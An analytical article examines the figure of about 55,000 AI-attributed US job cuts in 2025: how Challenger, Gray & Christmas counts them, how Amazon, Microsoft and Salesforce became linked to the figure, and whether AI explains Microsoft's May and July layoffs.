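# The 2025 job cuts at Amazon, Microsoft and Salesforce, and how far AI explains them

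## What the figure of 55,000 AI job cuts counts, and how three companies came to stand for it

In 2025, three large American technology companies made job cuts that drew wide attention. Microsoft cut around 15,000 jobs over the year, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Cuts 14,000 Corporate Jobs*. Amazon announced in October that it would cut about 14,000 of its roughly 350,000 corporate jobs, or 4% (Fortune, 2025). Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, shrank its customer support staff by about 4,000. News reports linked all three companies' cuts to artificial intelligence (AI) and to the statistic that AI accounted for about 55,000 US job cuts that year.

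The figure comes from a private firm, Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted the jobs in each announced cut for which the employer gave AI as the reason. The firm did not test whether AI had caused the cuts. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) warns that the newer figures also reflect employers' stated reasons and that the count "is not an independent measure of what drove each cut".

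### How the firm counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help the people they dismiss find new work. Early each month it publishes the Challenger report, a tally of the job cuts that US-based employers announced in the previous month, sorted by industry, state and reason. The quarterly totals go back to 1989, but the firm only added "Artificial Intelligence" as a reason in 2023.

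The clearest description of where the announcements come from is by CME Group (2026), the futures exchange operator. It says the report counts layoff announcements and draws on mass layoff data from state labour departments. US law requires large employers to file layoff notices with those departments, usually sixty days before a mass layoff. The report also includes cuts planned years ahead, long before any notice is due, so the firm behind the report must also use what companies tell the press and their investors.

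In the year-end issue of its *Challenger Report* (2026), dated 8 January, Challenger, Gray & Christmas explains how it counts job cuts only in two short notes under the tables. According to the first, some of the cuts are people who will take early retirement or another offer to leave, so a "job cut" need not be a dismissal. According to the second, the firm lists a cut either where the layoff takes place or at the company's headquarters, depending on the announcement. This can produce odd state totals. In January 2026 the parcel carrier UPS announced 30,000 cuts, and the total for Georgia, its home state, rose to 31,415 from 267 a year earlier. The notes give no rule for jobs outside the United States, which matters for multinationals. HP's plan of November 2025, for instance, was to cut 4,000 to 6,000 jobs worldwide.

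The year-end table lists 28 reasons, and their totals add up exactly to the year's 1,206,374 cuts, so each job is counted under only one reason. (The table doesn't show whether the firm sometimes splits a single announcement between reasons.) Companies seldom give just one reason for a large layoff, so somebody at the firm has to choose how to classify the cuts. That choice matters a great deal for the AI total, because executives tend to mention AI alongside efficiency, management layers and costs.

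The figures for January 2026 give some idea of how Challenger, Gray & Christmas decides which cuts to attribute to AI. Its *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month attributes 7,624 cuts to AI. Dow, the chemicals manufacturer, had announced roughly 4,500 cuts and cited a shift to AI and automation. Amazon had announced another 16,000. The AI total is large enough to include Dow's cut but not Amazon's. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer and usual spokesman, acknowledged that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had said AI would cost jobs in the coming years, but judged that this cut "appears to be due more to over hiring and reducing layers". It seems that a chief executive's general forecast about AI is not enough and that the company has to cite AI for the cut in question. Even then, the firm exercises some judgement.

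An announced cut is also only a plan. Econofact, a fact-checking site, points out that the number of layoffs that follow may differ, and CME Group adds that the report does not separate near-term cuts from later ones. A company may spread a cut over years, reach it by not replacing people who leave, or drop it. A single long-term plan can greatly raise one month's figure. In the November 2026 *Challenger Report*, Blumenfeld (2026) ranks consumer products first among industries, with 16,807 cuts, the sector's highest monthly total since at least 2012. The only company she names there is Procter & Gamble, which plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led the states with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year before. Challenger probably counted most or all of Procter & Gamble's four-year plan in a single month.

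### The result for 2025

Employers announced 1,206,374 job cuts in 2025, the most since 2020 and 58% more than in 2024. They cited AI for 54,836 of them, or 4.5%, the same share that Fortune (2026) gives. AI ranked sixth among the reasons the firm lists.

| Reason in the year-end report | Job cuts, 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| DOGE actions | 293,753 | 24.4% |
| Market and economic conditions | 253,206 | 21.0% |
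| Closing of a store, unit or department | 191,480 | 15.9% |
| Restructuring | 133,611 | 11.1% |
| Cost-cutting | 81,392 | 6.7% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 | 4.5% |
| No reason provided | 21,918 | 1.8% |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 1.7% |
| The other 20 reasons together | 155,959 | 12.9% |

DOGE, the Department of Government Efficiency, is the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal government. Its cuts fell on federal employees and contractors and have little to do with AI. Without them, the share of job cuts attributed to AI rises to 6.0%.

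The firm's report does not define the heading "Technological Update (possibly AI)", but it seems to cover employers that blamed new technology without saying it was AI. Adding all 20,219 of those cuts to the AI total would raise it to 75,055, or 6.2% of all cuts. An even larger number of AI-related cuts could be counted under "Restructuring" and "Cost-cutting", which together cover 215,003 jobs, nearly four times the AI figure. If an employer hands work to software and calls the resulting cuts a restructuring, they are counted there.

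Andy Challenger once thought this kind of concealment was the main problem. In an interview in Fortune (2024), when the AI count stood at just over 4,600, he said the firm was "certainly undercounting", because a company that mentioned AI got headlines for a month and most would rather "go under the radar". In the January 2026 report, he said it was difficult to say how big an effect AI was having on layoffs, and that the market "appears to be rewarding companies that mention it". If he was right both times, companies had reason to keep quiet about AI early on, and by the end of 2025 some had reason to bring it up, so the error in the count has probably changed direction. The 2025 total could be too low or too high as a measure of what AI did, and it is impossible to tell which from the count alone.

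By the end of 2025, the firm had counted 71,825 job cuts attributed to AI since 2023, about three quarters of them in 2025 alone. CBS News' *More companies are pointing to AI as they lay off employees* reports, using data from the firm, that 51,000 of the 55,000 cuts in 2025 were in technology. Technology companies announced 154,445 cuts in total that year, so even in that industry employers cited AI for only about a third.

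### From a count to a list of companies

Challenger, Gray & Christmas's year-end report gives a total for AI job cuts but doesn't list the companies or announcements behind it. Journalists and politicians supplied the company names.

The version that spread furthest goes back to an article by the American business broadcaster CNBC on 21 December 2025. Communicate's *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (2025) retells it, beginning with the firm's figures of about 1.17 million cuts for the year, nearly 55,000 of them due to AI. It then lists large technology companies that have "openly linked workforce reductions to their AI strategies": Amazon with 14,000, Microsoft with around 15,000, Salesforce with 4,000, and IBM, CrowdStrike and Workday. CNBC's data ran only to November, since 1.17 million is the January to November total from the issue the firm published on 4 December.

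This retelling does not claim that the firm attributed those companies' cuts to AI. A layoff can be linked to an "AI strategy" merely because the company cut jobs in the same year as it spent heavily on data centres. But because the total and the company names appear side by side, readers could easily take the named companies' cuts for a breakdown of the total, and some outlets did. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Take Over 50000 Jobs in 2025?* (2025) describes the total as a tally of announcements in which companies cited AI, and adds that Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and IBM "reportedly appear on this list", but the firm's reports contain no such list.

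CNBC was probably not the first to pair the figure with these companies. A report from the Office of Rep. Foushee (2025), a North Carolina Democrat, gives the same January-to-November count alongside 14 companies whose layoffs it links to "AI restructuring", including Amazon, Salesforce and Microsoft. The report is dated only December 2025, but it describes the delayed September employment figures as the latest available, which suggests it dates from the first half of the month.

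Foushee's list of 14 companies includes Verizon, whose 2025 cuts can't all belong in the AI total. *Challenger Report November 2025* (2025), by Challenger, Gray & Christmas, counts 15,139 telecommunications job cuts that month, "primarily on plans from Verizon", but only 6,280 cuts attributed to AI across all industries. More than half of 15,139 exceeds 6,280, so at least part of Verizon's cut, and quite possibly all of it, was attributed to another reason. CBS News, using the firm's data for the same year, gives different examples of 2025 cuts, including those at Workday, CrowdStrike, HP, Chegg, and Indeed and Glassdoor, but not those at Microsoft or Salesforce.

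The cuts at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce come to about 33,000 jobs. If the national total of 55,000 AI job cuts included all of them, these three employers would account for 60% of it.

Three slightly different totals are in circulation. The firm counted 54,694 AI-attributed job cuts from January to November 2025 and another 142 in December, which gives 54,836 for the full year. The third total, 54,883, appears in Telecomlive's *AI layoffs in 2025 crossed 50,000* (2025), which credits it to the firm "via CNBC", and in Particle.news' *Report Tallies 55,000 U.S. Job Cuts Attributed to AI in 2025* (2025). It matches neither the November nor the year-end report, and it cannot be a running total from December because it is higher than the full-year figure. The firm did publish a correction to its November report, but that concerned a comparison with 2024 and did not change the AI count. The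 third total most likely comes from a slip somewhere between the firm, CNBC and the outlets that copied CNBC. All three totals round to 55,000, but 54,836 is the one to use for 2025.

### Three meanings of "because of AI"

Even where an employer does cite AI, the phrase "because of AI" can describe quite different events. The examples here are invented.

- **Replacement:** AI now does work that the departed employee did. An insurer installs software that reads claim forms, finds that it works, and dismisses the forty clerks who used to read them.
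- **Anticipation:** managers cut jobs because they expect AI to reduce the need for staff later. A bank lets go a tenth of its analysts in March, on the strength of a system that it hopes to have running by the autumn.
- **Reallocation:** the company cuts jobs to move money or posts towards building and selling AI. A software maker closes its events team and spends the salaries on machine-learning engineers.

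The firm's AI category has included more than replacement almost from the start. Fortune's 2024 article says it covers cuts that companies made either because the technology had replaced tasks or "to free up resources to hire people with AI experience". Pinterest's announcement of January 2026 is an example of this second kind, reallocation. The company planned to cut 15% of its staff, and a spokesperson told CBS News that its AI strategy included "hiring AI-proficient talent".

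Cuts made in anticipation of AI are harder to separate out, because employers that expect AI to do a job soon often talk as if it already does. Oman Observer's *Did AI take your job, or was your employer ‘AI-Washing’?* (2026) describes executives who expect AI to bring large changes and "are now making cuts". In CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason*, George Denlinger of the staffing agency Robert Half is more suspicious of companies that "talk about using AI to do those jobs in the future". He considers some of this AI washing, which means saying AI drove a cut that a company made mainly for other reasons.

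Some cases fit none of the three. Chegg, an online study-help company, announced in October 2025 that it would cut 45% of its workforce, citing the "new realities of AI" and reduced traffic from Google. AI seems to have hurt demand for Chegg's product rather than taken over its employees' work.

The 54,836 jobs are a mixture of replacement, anticipation and reallocation in unknown proportions, though public discussion tends to assume replacement. Speaking to CBS News about the pressure on companies to show gains from their AI spending, Andy Challenger said, "That means jobs being replaced with artificial intelligence," but his firm's count is not specific enough to show this. Only replacement is evidence of what AI systems can already do in a workplace. A cut made in anticipation is evidence of what managers believe, and they may be wrong and hire again. Reallocation doesn't require an AI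 system to do anyone's job, since a company could reallocate in the same way towards any product it thought would sell. Working out which explanation applies requires looking at what each company said and did.

### The count in 2026

AI-attributed job cuts have since grown far beyond the 2025 level. By the end of June 2026, the year's count had reached about 101,740, nearly double the total for all of 2025, according to Forkast News (2026). The newest report, published on 3 December, puts the count for January to November at 142,393, according to the Chinese business outlet CFi.CN (*11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026) and the Polish business outlet CEO Magazyn Polska (*Zwolnienia związane z AI. W USA zapowiedziano 75 tys. cięć*, 2026). That is 160% more than in the same months of 2025.

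Over the same period, total job cuts for all reasons fell by 41%, to 692,510, so AI's share rose to 21%. Part of that rise came from the end of the DOGE cuts, which had inflated the 2025 total. Without them, AI's share for January to November still rises from about 6% to 21%, so most of the change comes from employers citing AI more often.

The growth has been uneven. Employers cited AI for 15,341 cuts in March, a quarter of that month's total and more than for any other reason, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2026). In May the number was 38,579, according to CME Group's summary, which is over a quarter of the eleven-month count. August, September and October together had fewer than 9,000. November had 20,992, more than 16 times the October figure. Swings this large fit a count driven by a few very large announcements better than one driven by software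 steadily taking over tasks across the economy.

The employers citing AI have also changed. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) reprints Andy Challenger's remarks that in November they were "consumer products makers and insurers, not just technology companies", and that they were tying AI and automation to long-term plans. CFi.CN names Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate. Procter & Gamble's plan runs to 2030, so many of the jobs behind the November figure probably still exist. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that nothing in the data supported talk of AI replacing workers en masse.

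## Microsoft, May 2025: about 6,000 jobs and no mention of AI

On 13 May 2025, Microsoft began laying off about 6,000 people, its largest layoff since it cut 10,000 jobs in early 2023. The layoffs reached every part of the business, including LinkedIn and Xbox (O'Brien, 2025, *Microsoft began its largest mass layoff in years*). The company did not mention AI and described the layoffs as "organizational changes necessary to best position the company for success in a dynamic marketplace".

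The total is approximate. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Says It's Cutting 6,000 Workers Across the Company* (2025) attributes the 6,000 figure to Microsoft, while O'Brien reports that the company did not disclose a total. Both put the cut at just under 3% of staff. Microsoft's most recent published headcount was 228,000, 3% of which is 6,840, and this probably explains why some outlets wrote "6,000 to 7,000".

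On its earnings call of 30 April, Microsoft (2025) reported quarterly revenue of $70.1 billion, up 13% from a year earlier, and an operating margin of 46%. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed the better-than-expected margin partly to "reducing layers with fewer managers". She said headcount was 2% higher than a year earlier but slightly lower than in the previous quarter.

### The smaller cuts in January and June

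Microsoft had already dismissed some people in January, citing poor performance. IT Brew's *Layoffs at Microsoft follow industry lead* (2025) puts that round at less than 1% of the workforce, or fewer than about 2,300 people, in teams that included security, sales, gaming and devices. A spokesperson said that performance played no part in the May cuts.

On 2 June, Microsoft told more than 300 people that they would lose their jobs and confirmed that these cuts were in addition to the 6,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Cuts Hundreds of Jobs After Firing 6,000 in May* (2025). The company used the "dynamic marketplace" sentence again. A much larger cut in July took the total since May to about 15,000.

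### Who lost their jobs in Washington State

Microsoft published no breakdown of the 6,000 jobs by occupation. The best substitute is the layoff notice it filed in Washington, its home state, which covers about a third of the jobs. GeekWire's *Microsoft will cut nearly 2000 jobs in Washington state* reports that 1,985 people, 475 of them remote workers, would lose their jobs on 12 July. Microsoft had about 54,000 employees in the Seattle region, so it cut a somewhat larger share of its workforce there than across the company.

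The May figures below come from TechRadar's *Programmers bore the brunt of Microsoft's layoffs in its home state*. The June figures come from GeekWire, which obtained the state's data on the June layoffs.

| Occupation | Jobs cut, May | Share | Jobs cut, June | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 817 | 41% | 67 | 22% |
| Product management | 373 | 19% | 39 | 13% |
| Technical program management | 218 | 11% | 35 | 11% |
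| Business program management | 55 | 3% | 22 | 7% |
| All other occupations | 522 | 26% | 142 | 47% |
| Total | 1,985 | 100% | 305 | 100% |

Product managers decide what a product should do and guide it to launch, and program managers coordinate the teams that build it. Together with the engineers, they made up about three quarters of the May cut in Washington. In *Microsoft layoffs hit coders hardest with AI costs on the rise*, Ford and Day (2025) found from the state documents that few sales or marketing staff there lost their jobs.

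The notice doesn't show that Microsoft singled out its engineers, because it covers only the people who left. Engineers' 41% share of the Washington cuts would be disproportionate only if they made up less than 41% of the company's staff in the state. Across the whole company, about 80,000 of 228,000 employees, or 35%, worked in product research and development in mid-2025, and the share is probably higher around the headquarters. The Washington figures are also a poor guide to the other 4,000 cuts, which fell in places with a different mix of jobs.

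The figures for managers fit badly with Microsoft's stated aim. Managers held about 17% of the jobs cut in Washington, and Ford and Day point out that managers made up about the same percentage of the whole company at the end of 2023. If a company cuts managers and other employees at the same rate, the number of employees per manager stays the same.

That doesn't prove the stated aim was false. Halverson's *Hit hardest in Microsoft layoffs?* cites internal memos from several divisions announcing that managers would have more people reporting to them. Microsoft could have achieved some of this by turning managers into ordinary team members, which would not appear in a layoff notice. But at least in Washington, reducing the number of managers can't be the main explanation for the cut, because five out of six people laid off managed nobody.

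### Why people suspected AI

Halverson reports that news of the layoffs had leaked in April, and that staff expected them to affect middle managers and product managers, not software engineers. One engineer, who lost her job on a call with about 150 other people, said she had asked her superiors few questions beforehand because she didn't expect to be affected.

Microsoft's official explanation was therefore incomplete, and a remark by its chief executive, Satya Nadella, seemed to supply what was missing. On 29 April, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had asked him how much of Microsoft's code AI was writing. They were speaking at LlamaCon, Meta's event for developers who use its AI models. According to GeekWire (2025), Nadella replied that software had probably written "maybe 20, 30%" of the code in Microsoft's repos and in some of its projects. (Repos, or repositories, are where a company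 stores its code.) Neither man directly discussed how this might affect the number of engineers they employed.

Two weeks later, hundreds of Microsoft engineers were out of work. Ford and Day wrote that the cuts showed "even software developers are at risk in the age of artificial intelligence". TechRadar went further and treated it as apparent that Microsoft was replacing people with AI, although Microsoft's email to the site only repeated the "dynamic marketplace" sentence and the aim of fewer layers.

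GeekWire noted in both May and June 2025 that Microsoft had not said whether AI tools played a direct role in the cuts. When the company cut another 4,800 jobs in July 2026, Coleman, its head of personnel, told staff in a memo, *The latest in our company transformation*, that the roles "are not being replaced by AI". She did not mention the 2025 cuts.

In May, Daniel Zhao, an economist at the workplace review site Glassdoor, argued in KSL's *Microsoft lays off about 3% of its workforce* that trimming management layers did not sound like the work of AI: "You're not expecting ChatGPT to replace the manager." His point about managers is reasonable, but he takes Microsoft's description of the cut at face value, and most of the people who left in Washington were not managers. The argument that AI explains the cut therefore has to rest on the engineers, and so depends on what Nadella's percentage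 means.

### What the percentage measures

Nadella gave a rough estimate on stage, qualified with "maybe", "probably" and "some of our projects". Later coverage dropped those qualifications: SiliconANGLE's *Satya Nadella says AI is now writing 30% of Microsoft's code* (2025) put the figure at as much as 30% of all the code in the company's repositories, and GeekWire's June article put it at up to 30% of Microsoft's code.

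Nadella's figure was probably a share of the new code in certain projects. His phrase "the code that is inside of our repos today" would literally include decades of old Windows and Office code, and it is hard to believe that AI had written a quarter of that by April 2025. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI generates fantastic Python code* reports that he clarified that the AI was writing new code rather than overhauling old code. Of the programming languages, he was most impressed by the results in Python and thought those in C++ still needed improvement. The Verge's *Up to 30 percent of some Microsoft code* cautions that it isn't clear how Microsoft measured the share or how much code was involved.

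The percentage also doesn't measure the work people did to get the code into use. Google published a similar figure in October 2024, saying that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) notes that engineers had reviewed and accepted the code counted in that figure. An engineer who asks for a function, reads the result, corrects it and approves it has done some of the work, even if the AI typed every line.

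On the April earnings call, Nadella said Microsoft was "previewing" an AI agent (software that carries out tasks in several steps) that could do programming work without an engineer alongside. The company's established coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, already had more than 15 million users. If Microsoft's engineers were getting 20% to 30% of their new code from AI that spring, most of it probably came from tools they were operating themselves.

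### From a share of code to a number of engineers

*Time Warp* (Kumar, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 484 Microsoft developers in the United States and India, taken in the summer of 2024, less than a year before the cut. The developers spent only about 11% of their working time on coding and 12% on meetings and communication. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and reviewing other people's code 5%, with the rest spread over eleven other activities. These figures are rough because only 8% of the developers invited completed the survey, they estimated their own hours, and Microsoft was in the middle of a security drive at the time.

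If AI wrote 30% of the code on every project, and engineers saved all the time they would have spent writing it, they would gain 30% of the 11% of the working week they spend writing code. That is 3.3% of the week, or about 80 minutes in a 40-hour week.

A saving of 3.3% is close to the share of jobs that Microsoft cut, so the arithmetic alone doesn't rule out that AI made some of them unnecessary. But the assumptions are generous, since Nadella was speaking only of some projects and engineers have to check what the AI writes. The saving is also spread across many engineers. Thirty of them would each have to save 80 minutes to free up one person's week, and they may be working on thirty different things.

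A broader definition of coding gives a larger number. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, in which developers spent more than 60% of their time on coding, including debugging, refactoring (tidying up existing code) and similar work. If AI took over 30% of that work, it would save 18% of the week. Nadella's figure doesn't support this calculation, because he was talking about writing code, not debugging it. In the same survey, one in five developers reported saving eight hours or more a week, which suggests that some were saving a lot of time by 2025.

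Another test is how much more developers produce when AI writes part of their code. If a 30% share meant that a team needed 30% fewer engineers for the same output, each remaining engineer would have to produce about 43% more (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). For *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on code published on GitHub, Microsoft's platform for storing and sharing code. They found that AI was writing about 30% of US contributors' functions by December 2024, a share they compare to Microsoft's. They also compared each developer's output at different levels of AI use and found that going from none to 30% was associated with only 2.4% more commits, the batches of changes that developers save to a project.

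That estimate is probably too low, since Daniotti and colleagues say errors in detecting AI code tend to shrink it. They also looked only at open-source Python, which may differ from work inside a company. They cite a field experiment in which developers with AI tools made 13.6% more commits, and a study of GitHub Copilot's gradual release that found a 5.5% increase. In laboratory experiments, people finished programming tasks 21% to 55% faster, but those tasks leave out the meetings and design work that fill much of a real week. The results from everyday work are all far below 43%.

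If its engineers became much more productive, Microsoft could employ fewer of them or build more software, depending on how much it could sell.

### Replacement, anticipation or reallocation

There is little sign that AI replaced the workers cut in May, and the internal memos that Halverson quotes suggest it did not. An executive in the Windows division wrote that there would be more developers for each product manager, and that the remaining product managers would each cover more ground. Some managers speculated that developers would take on some of the product managers' work. If AI had been taking over the engineers' jobs, Microsoft would more likely have planned for fewer developers per product manager. A few of the 817 engineers may have lost their jobs because AI tools let their teams manage without them, but nobody has identified such a case.

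The possibility that Microsoft cut jobs in anticipation of AI's effects is harder to dismiss. In the week before LlamaCon, Microsoft published a report in which it imagined every worker as an "agent boss" in charge of a fleet of AI agents, so its leaders clearly expected AI to change how many people did each kind of work. But no executive publicly gave that expectation as a reason for the May cut.

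The evidence is strongest for reallocation. Scott Guthrie, who ran Microsoft's cloud and AI group, told his staff in a memo that week that he had spent months moving people between teams "to cover investment needs in critical priorities and avoid job eliminations". His group still lost jobs, but fewer than it otherwise would have. Ford and Day report that the people dismissed included some who worked on AI projects.

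Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, came closest to confirming this reading in July, in GeekWire's *Microsoft President Brad Smith on AI investments, job cuts*. He said that AI efficiency gains were "not a predominant factor" in the layoffs since May, and pointed to the need to move resources towards areas of growth. He also acknowledged that rising capital spending, much of it on data centres for AI, had put pressure on operating costs, which in the technology industry are mostly employee costs. Smith had good reason to play down the idea that AI was replacing Microsoft's staff. But he was speaking about the May and July cuts together, and he didn't say how many of the 6,000 jobs in May were cut to make room for that spending.

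## Microsoft, July 2025: about 9,000 jobs and the chief executive's memo

On 2 July 2025, the second day of its financial year, Microsoft began sending layoff notices to about 9,000 people, about 50% more than in May. It again gave no exact total. According to Fortune (2025), it said only that the cut was about 4% of the workforce it had a year earlier. Four percent of that workforce of 228,000 is 9,120, which is probably why some outlets write 9,100.

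Microsoft's official reason had barely changed either. It repeated its sentence about a "dynamic marketplace", and Edwards (2025), in *Microsoft lays off 9,000 in AI drive*, adds that the company wanted fewer managers and simpler products, procedures and roles. Edwards acknowledges that Microsoft had not directly attributed the layoffs to AI replacing people, but thinks their timing and focus suggest "a leaner, more automated organization". The article's only evidence of automation is Nadella's remark about AI-written code, which is weak evidence of how many engineers Microsoft needs.

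### Which teams lost jobs

Engineers and product managers, who dominated the May notice, probably made up a smaller share of the July cut. Fortune reports that Microsoft's July notice to Washington State covered 830 jobs tied to its Redmond headquarters, which is about 9% of the total. Washington accounted for about a third of the May cut. Microsoft named its sales division among the teams affected in July, and the cut also hit Xbox, its video game business. Both have many staff outside Washington.

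Xbox staff got a fuller explanation than the press did. In a memo that Insider Gaming's *Phil Spencer’s Memo to Staff About Upcoming Microsoft and Xbox Layoffs* reproduces, Phil Spencer, then head of the division, wrote that Xbox would "end or decrease work in certain areas of the business" and follow the rest of Microsoft in removing layers of management, so that it could focus on "strategic growth areas". He also acknowledged that the cuts came when Xbox had more players than before, and argued that its current success was due to "tough decisions we've made previously", as TweakTown's *Phil Spencer's memo on mass Xbox layoffs leaks online* quotes him.

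Microsoft cancelled a new version of the spy game *Perfect Dark* and an online role-playing game at ZeniMax, one of its game companies, and closed a studio, The Initiative, according to Gaming Amigos. King, which makes *Candy Crush*, was to lose about 200 people, a tenth of its staff, according to Procurement Magazine's *Microsoft Cuts 9,000 Jobs as it Seeks to Reduce Costs* (2025).

AI didn't take over the work on a cancelled game, because nobody does that work any more. Microsoft may have put the money it saved into AI, which would make the Xbox cuts a case of reallocation, but Spencer didn't mention that in his memo. The Xbox cuts also can't be taken as representative of the whole round, since Microsoft indicated that most of the people affected worked elsewhere.

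The sales cuts are harder to judge. The customers remain after the sales staff leave, so someone or something has to take over their accounts. A remark by Microsoft's head of sales a week later suggested that AI was starting to handle some of the smaller accounts.

### How the total of 15,000 adds up

The figure of 15,000 that the press uses for Microsoft's 2025 layoffs is the sum of the rounds in May, June and July.

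| Round in 2025 | Jobs cut | Part of the 15,000? |
|---|---|---|
| January (poor performance) | Fewer than about 2,300 | No |
| May | About 6,000 | Yes |
| June | More than 300 | Yes |
| July | About 9,000 | Yes |

The last three rounds cut about 15,300 jobs, or 6.7% of Microsoft's 228,000 employees. Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Says Layoffs Are ‘Weighing Heavily’ On Him*, correctly counts the 15,000 job cuts from May. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Satya Nadella on the ‘enigma of success’ in the age of AI*, counts them from January, but including the January dismissals would raise the total to as much as 17,600.

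Microsoft seems to have made no other large cut that year. In October 2026, *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* (Herrera, 2026) still put the 2025 total at more than 15,000. That figure is worldwide, so it can't be compared directly with a count of American jobs. It also doesn't subtract the people Microsoft hired in the same months.

### What Nadella wrote on 24 July

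Three weeks after the July cut, Nadella sent all employees a memo, *Recommitting to our why, what, and how* (2025), which Microsoft also published on its blog. Morale was poor. GeekWire (2025) describes reports of abrupt dismissals and a culture of fear, and quotes a former engineer who called Microsoft "a shameful company".

Nadella began by saying that the layoffs had been "weighing heavily" on him, and he thanked the people who had left. He then acknowledged the "seeming incongruence of the times we're in". Microsoft was "thriving" by every objective measure, he wrote, and was investing more in equipment and buildings than ever. Its headcount was "relatively unchanged", and the industry was paying some of its talent more than ever. Yet Microsoft had also "undergone layoffs".

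The claim about thriving was accurate. Six days later, Microsoft (2025) reported that revenue in the quarter to June had risen 18% to $76.4 billion and net income 24% to $27.2 billion. The remark about pay probably refers to AI researchers. GeekWire cites a *Financial Times* count of more than 24 people Microsoft had hired in six months from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

Nadella attributed the puzzle to "the enigma of success in an industry that has no franchise value". Jackson explains franchise value as a lasting competitive advantage or brand loyalty, and guesses that Nadella meant the AI industry, where long-term profits are uncertain. But Nadella had used similar words before the layoffs. In the shareholder letter in Microsoft's *Annual Report 2024* (2024), he wrote that the company had lasted for decades "in an industry with no franchise value" because it had reinvented itself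 each time the technology changed. He most likely meant that no technology company can rely on its past success.

The view that the industry has no franchise value is reasonable, but it hardly explains the layoffs. If it is true, it was as true in 2024 as in 2025, and it applies as much to companies that are hiring as to those that are cutting. It doesn't show why Microsoft cut about 9,000 jobs in July, or why it cut those particular ones. Jackson writes that "any semblance of an explanation" ends with the phrase about franchise value.

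Nadella also wrote that employees would face a difficult process of "unlearning" and "learning". He said Microsoft had to keep its current business growing while creating new kinds of product with "new business models and a new production function". In economics, a production function describes how much output a company gets from given amounts of labour and capital. Nadella may have been hinting that Microsoft would use more computing power and fewer people for the same output. However, he was describing products Microsoft still had to create, and he didn't connect the idea to the jobs it had just cut.

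Nadella first mentioned AI by name after this, in the part of the memo on Microsoft's mission. He wrote that Bill Gates's idea of a "software factory" was no longer enough, and that Microsoft should become an "intelligence engine" that lets people and organisations build their own tools. He asked employees to imagine all eight billion people able to call on a researcher, an analyst or a coding agent. He then set out three priorities (security, quality and "AI transformation") and promised to rework every layer of Microsoft's technology for AI, from infrastructure to applications.

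The last part of the memo, on culture, comes closest to connecting AI with jobs. Nadella wrote that the shift to AI was changing both Microsoft's products and "how we are structured and how we work together every day". He said that teams were reorganising, that people's responsibilities were growing, and that it "might feel messy at times". He compared the period to the early 1990s, when PCs became standard in homes and offices.

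Nadella discussed the layoffs only at the start of the memo, before he mentioned AI. A reader has to combine the two parts to conclude that he was admitting AI caused the layoffs. Lichtenberg does something like this when he writes that Microsoft was moving part of its workforce "to make room for these new bets". He may well be right, and that would be reallocation, but it is his interpretation. The memo does show that Nadella expected AI to change how Microsoft organised its staff.

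### The call-centre savings

Two other senior executives had spoken more directly about AI and jobs earlier in July. One was Judson Althoff, the chief commercial officer, who ran sales. In a presentation the week after the cut, he told employees that AI had saved Microsoft more than $500 million in its call centres the previous year, and that employees and customers were more satisfied. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025) attributes this account to one unnamed person familiar with his remarks.

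Althoff also said that AI tools were raising productivity in sales, customer service and software engineering. According to an excerpt from the same report in Slashdot's *Microsoft Touts $500 Million in AI Savings While Slashing Jobs* (2025), Microsoft was also starting to use AI to deal with smaller customers. Althoff called this effort "nascent" but said it was already generating tens of millions of dollars.

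The claim that AI saved $500 million in call centres is the best evidence of replacement in what Microsoft's executives said that summer. A call centre's main cost is its staff, so it is hard to see how AI could save that much without reducing the hours that people work. If each agent costs $50,000 a year, $500 million would pay for 10,000 agents for a year, which is more than the roughly 9,000 jobs cut in July.

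But those agents can't simply be the people Microsoft laid off in July. Althoff was describing savings from the previous year, and Microsoft's headcount did not fall between June 2024 and June 2025. If Microsoft saved money by using fewer agents, either many of those agents worked for outside contractors, whose staff aren't counted in Microsoft's headcount or layoffs, or Microsoft hired about as many people for other work. Some of the savings may also have come from not hiring more agents as the number of calls grew. The report doesn't explain how the savings were calculated, and Althoff was in charge of selling Microsoft's AI tools to other companies, so he had an interest in presenting a large figure.

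The use of AI for smaller customers could better explain the July cut, because that cut did include sales jobs, though none of Althoff's reported remarks link the two. If Microsoft let some salespeople go because of a system that Althoff called nascent, it was acting at least partly on what it expected the system to do later.

### Brad Smith's denial

In the same week, at the launch of a $4 billion programme to train people in AI, Brad Smith said that AI efficiency gains were "not a predominant factor" in the layoffs. The first question was what he would say to former employees who blamed AI for losing their jobs. He also rejected the idea that the gains had already led to the cuts. GeekWire quotes him as saying, "I don't think that's the story in this instance." He said the layoffs reflected the needs of the business, not people's performance, and he expected AI to reshape jobs at Microsoft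 and everywhere else in the long run.

Smith's wording does not rule out AI as a factor. Thurrott's *Yes, AI is to Blame for the Microsoft Layoffs* points out that a factor can play a part without being "predominant". It concludes that AI was behind the layoffs, but not for the reasons many people suspected. Smith's admission that record capital spending had put pressure on Microsoft's other costs is stronger evidence for that conclusion than his wording.

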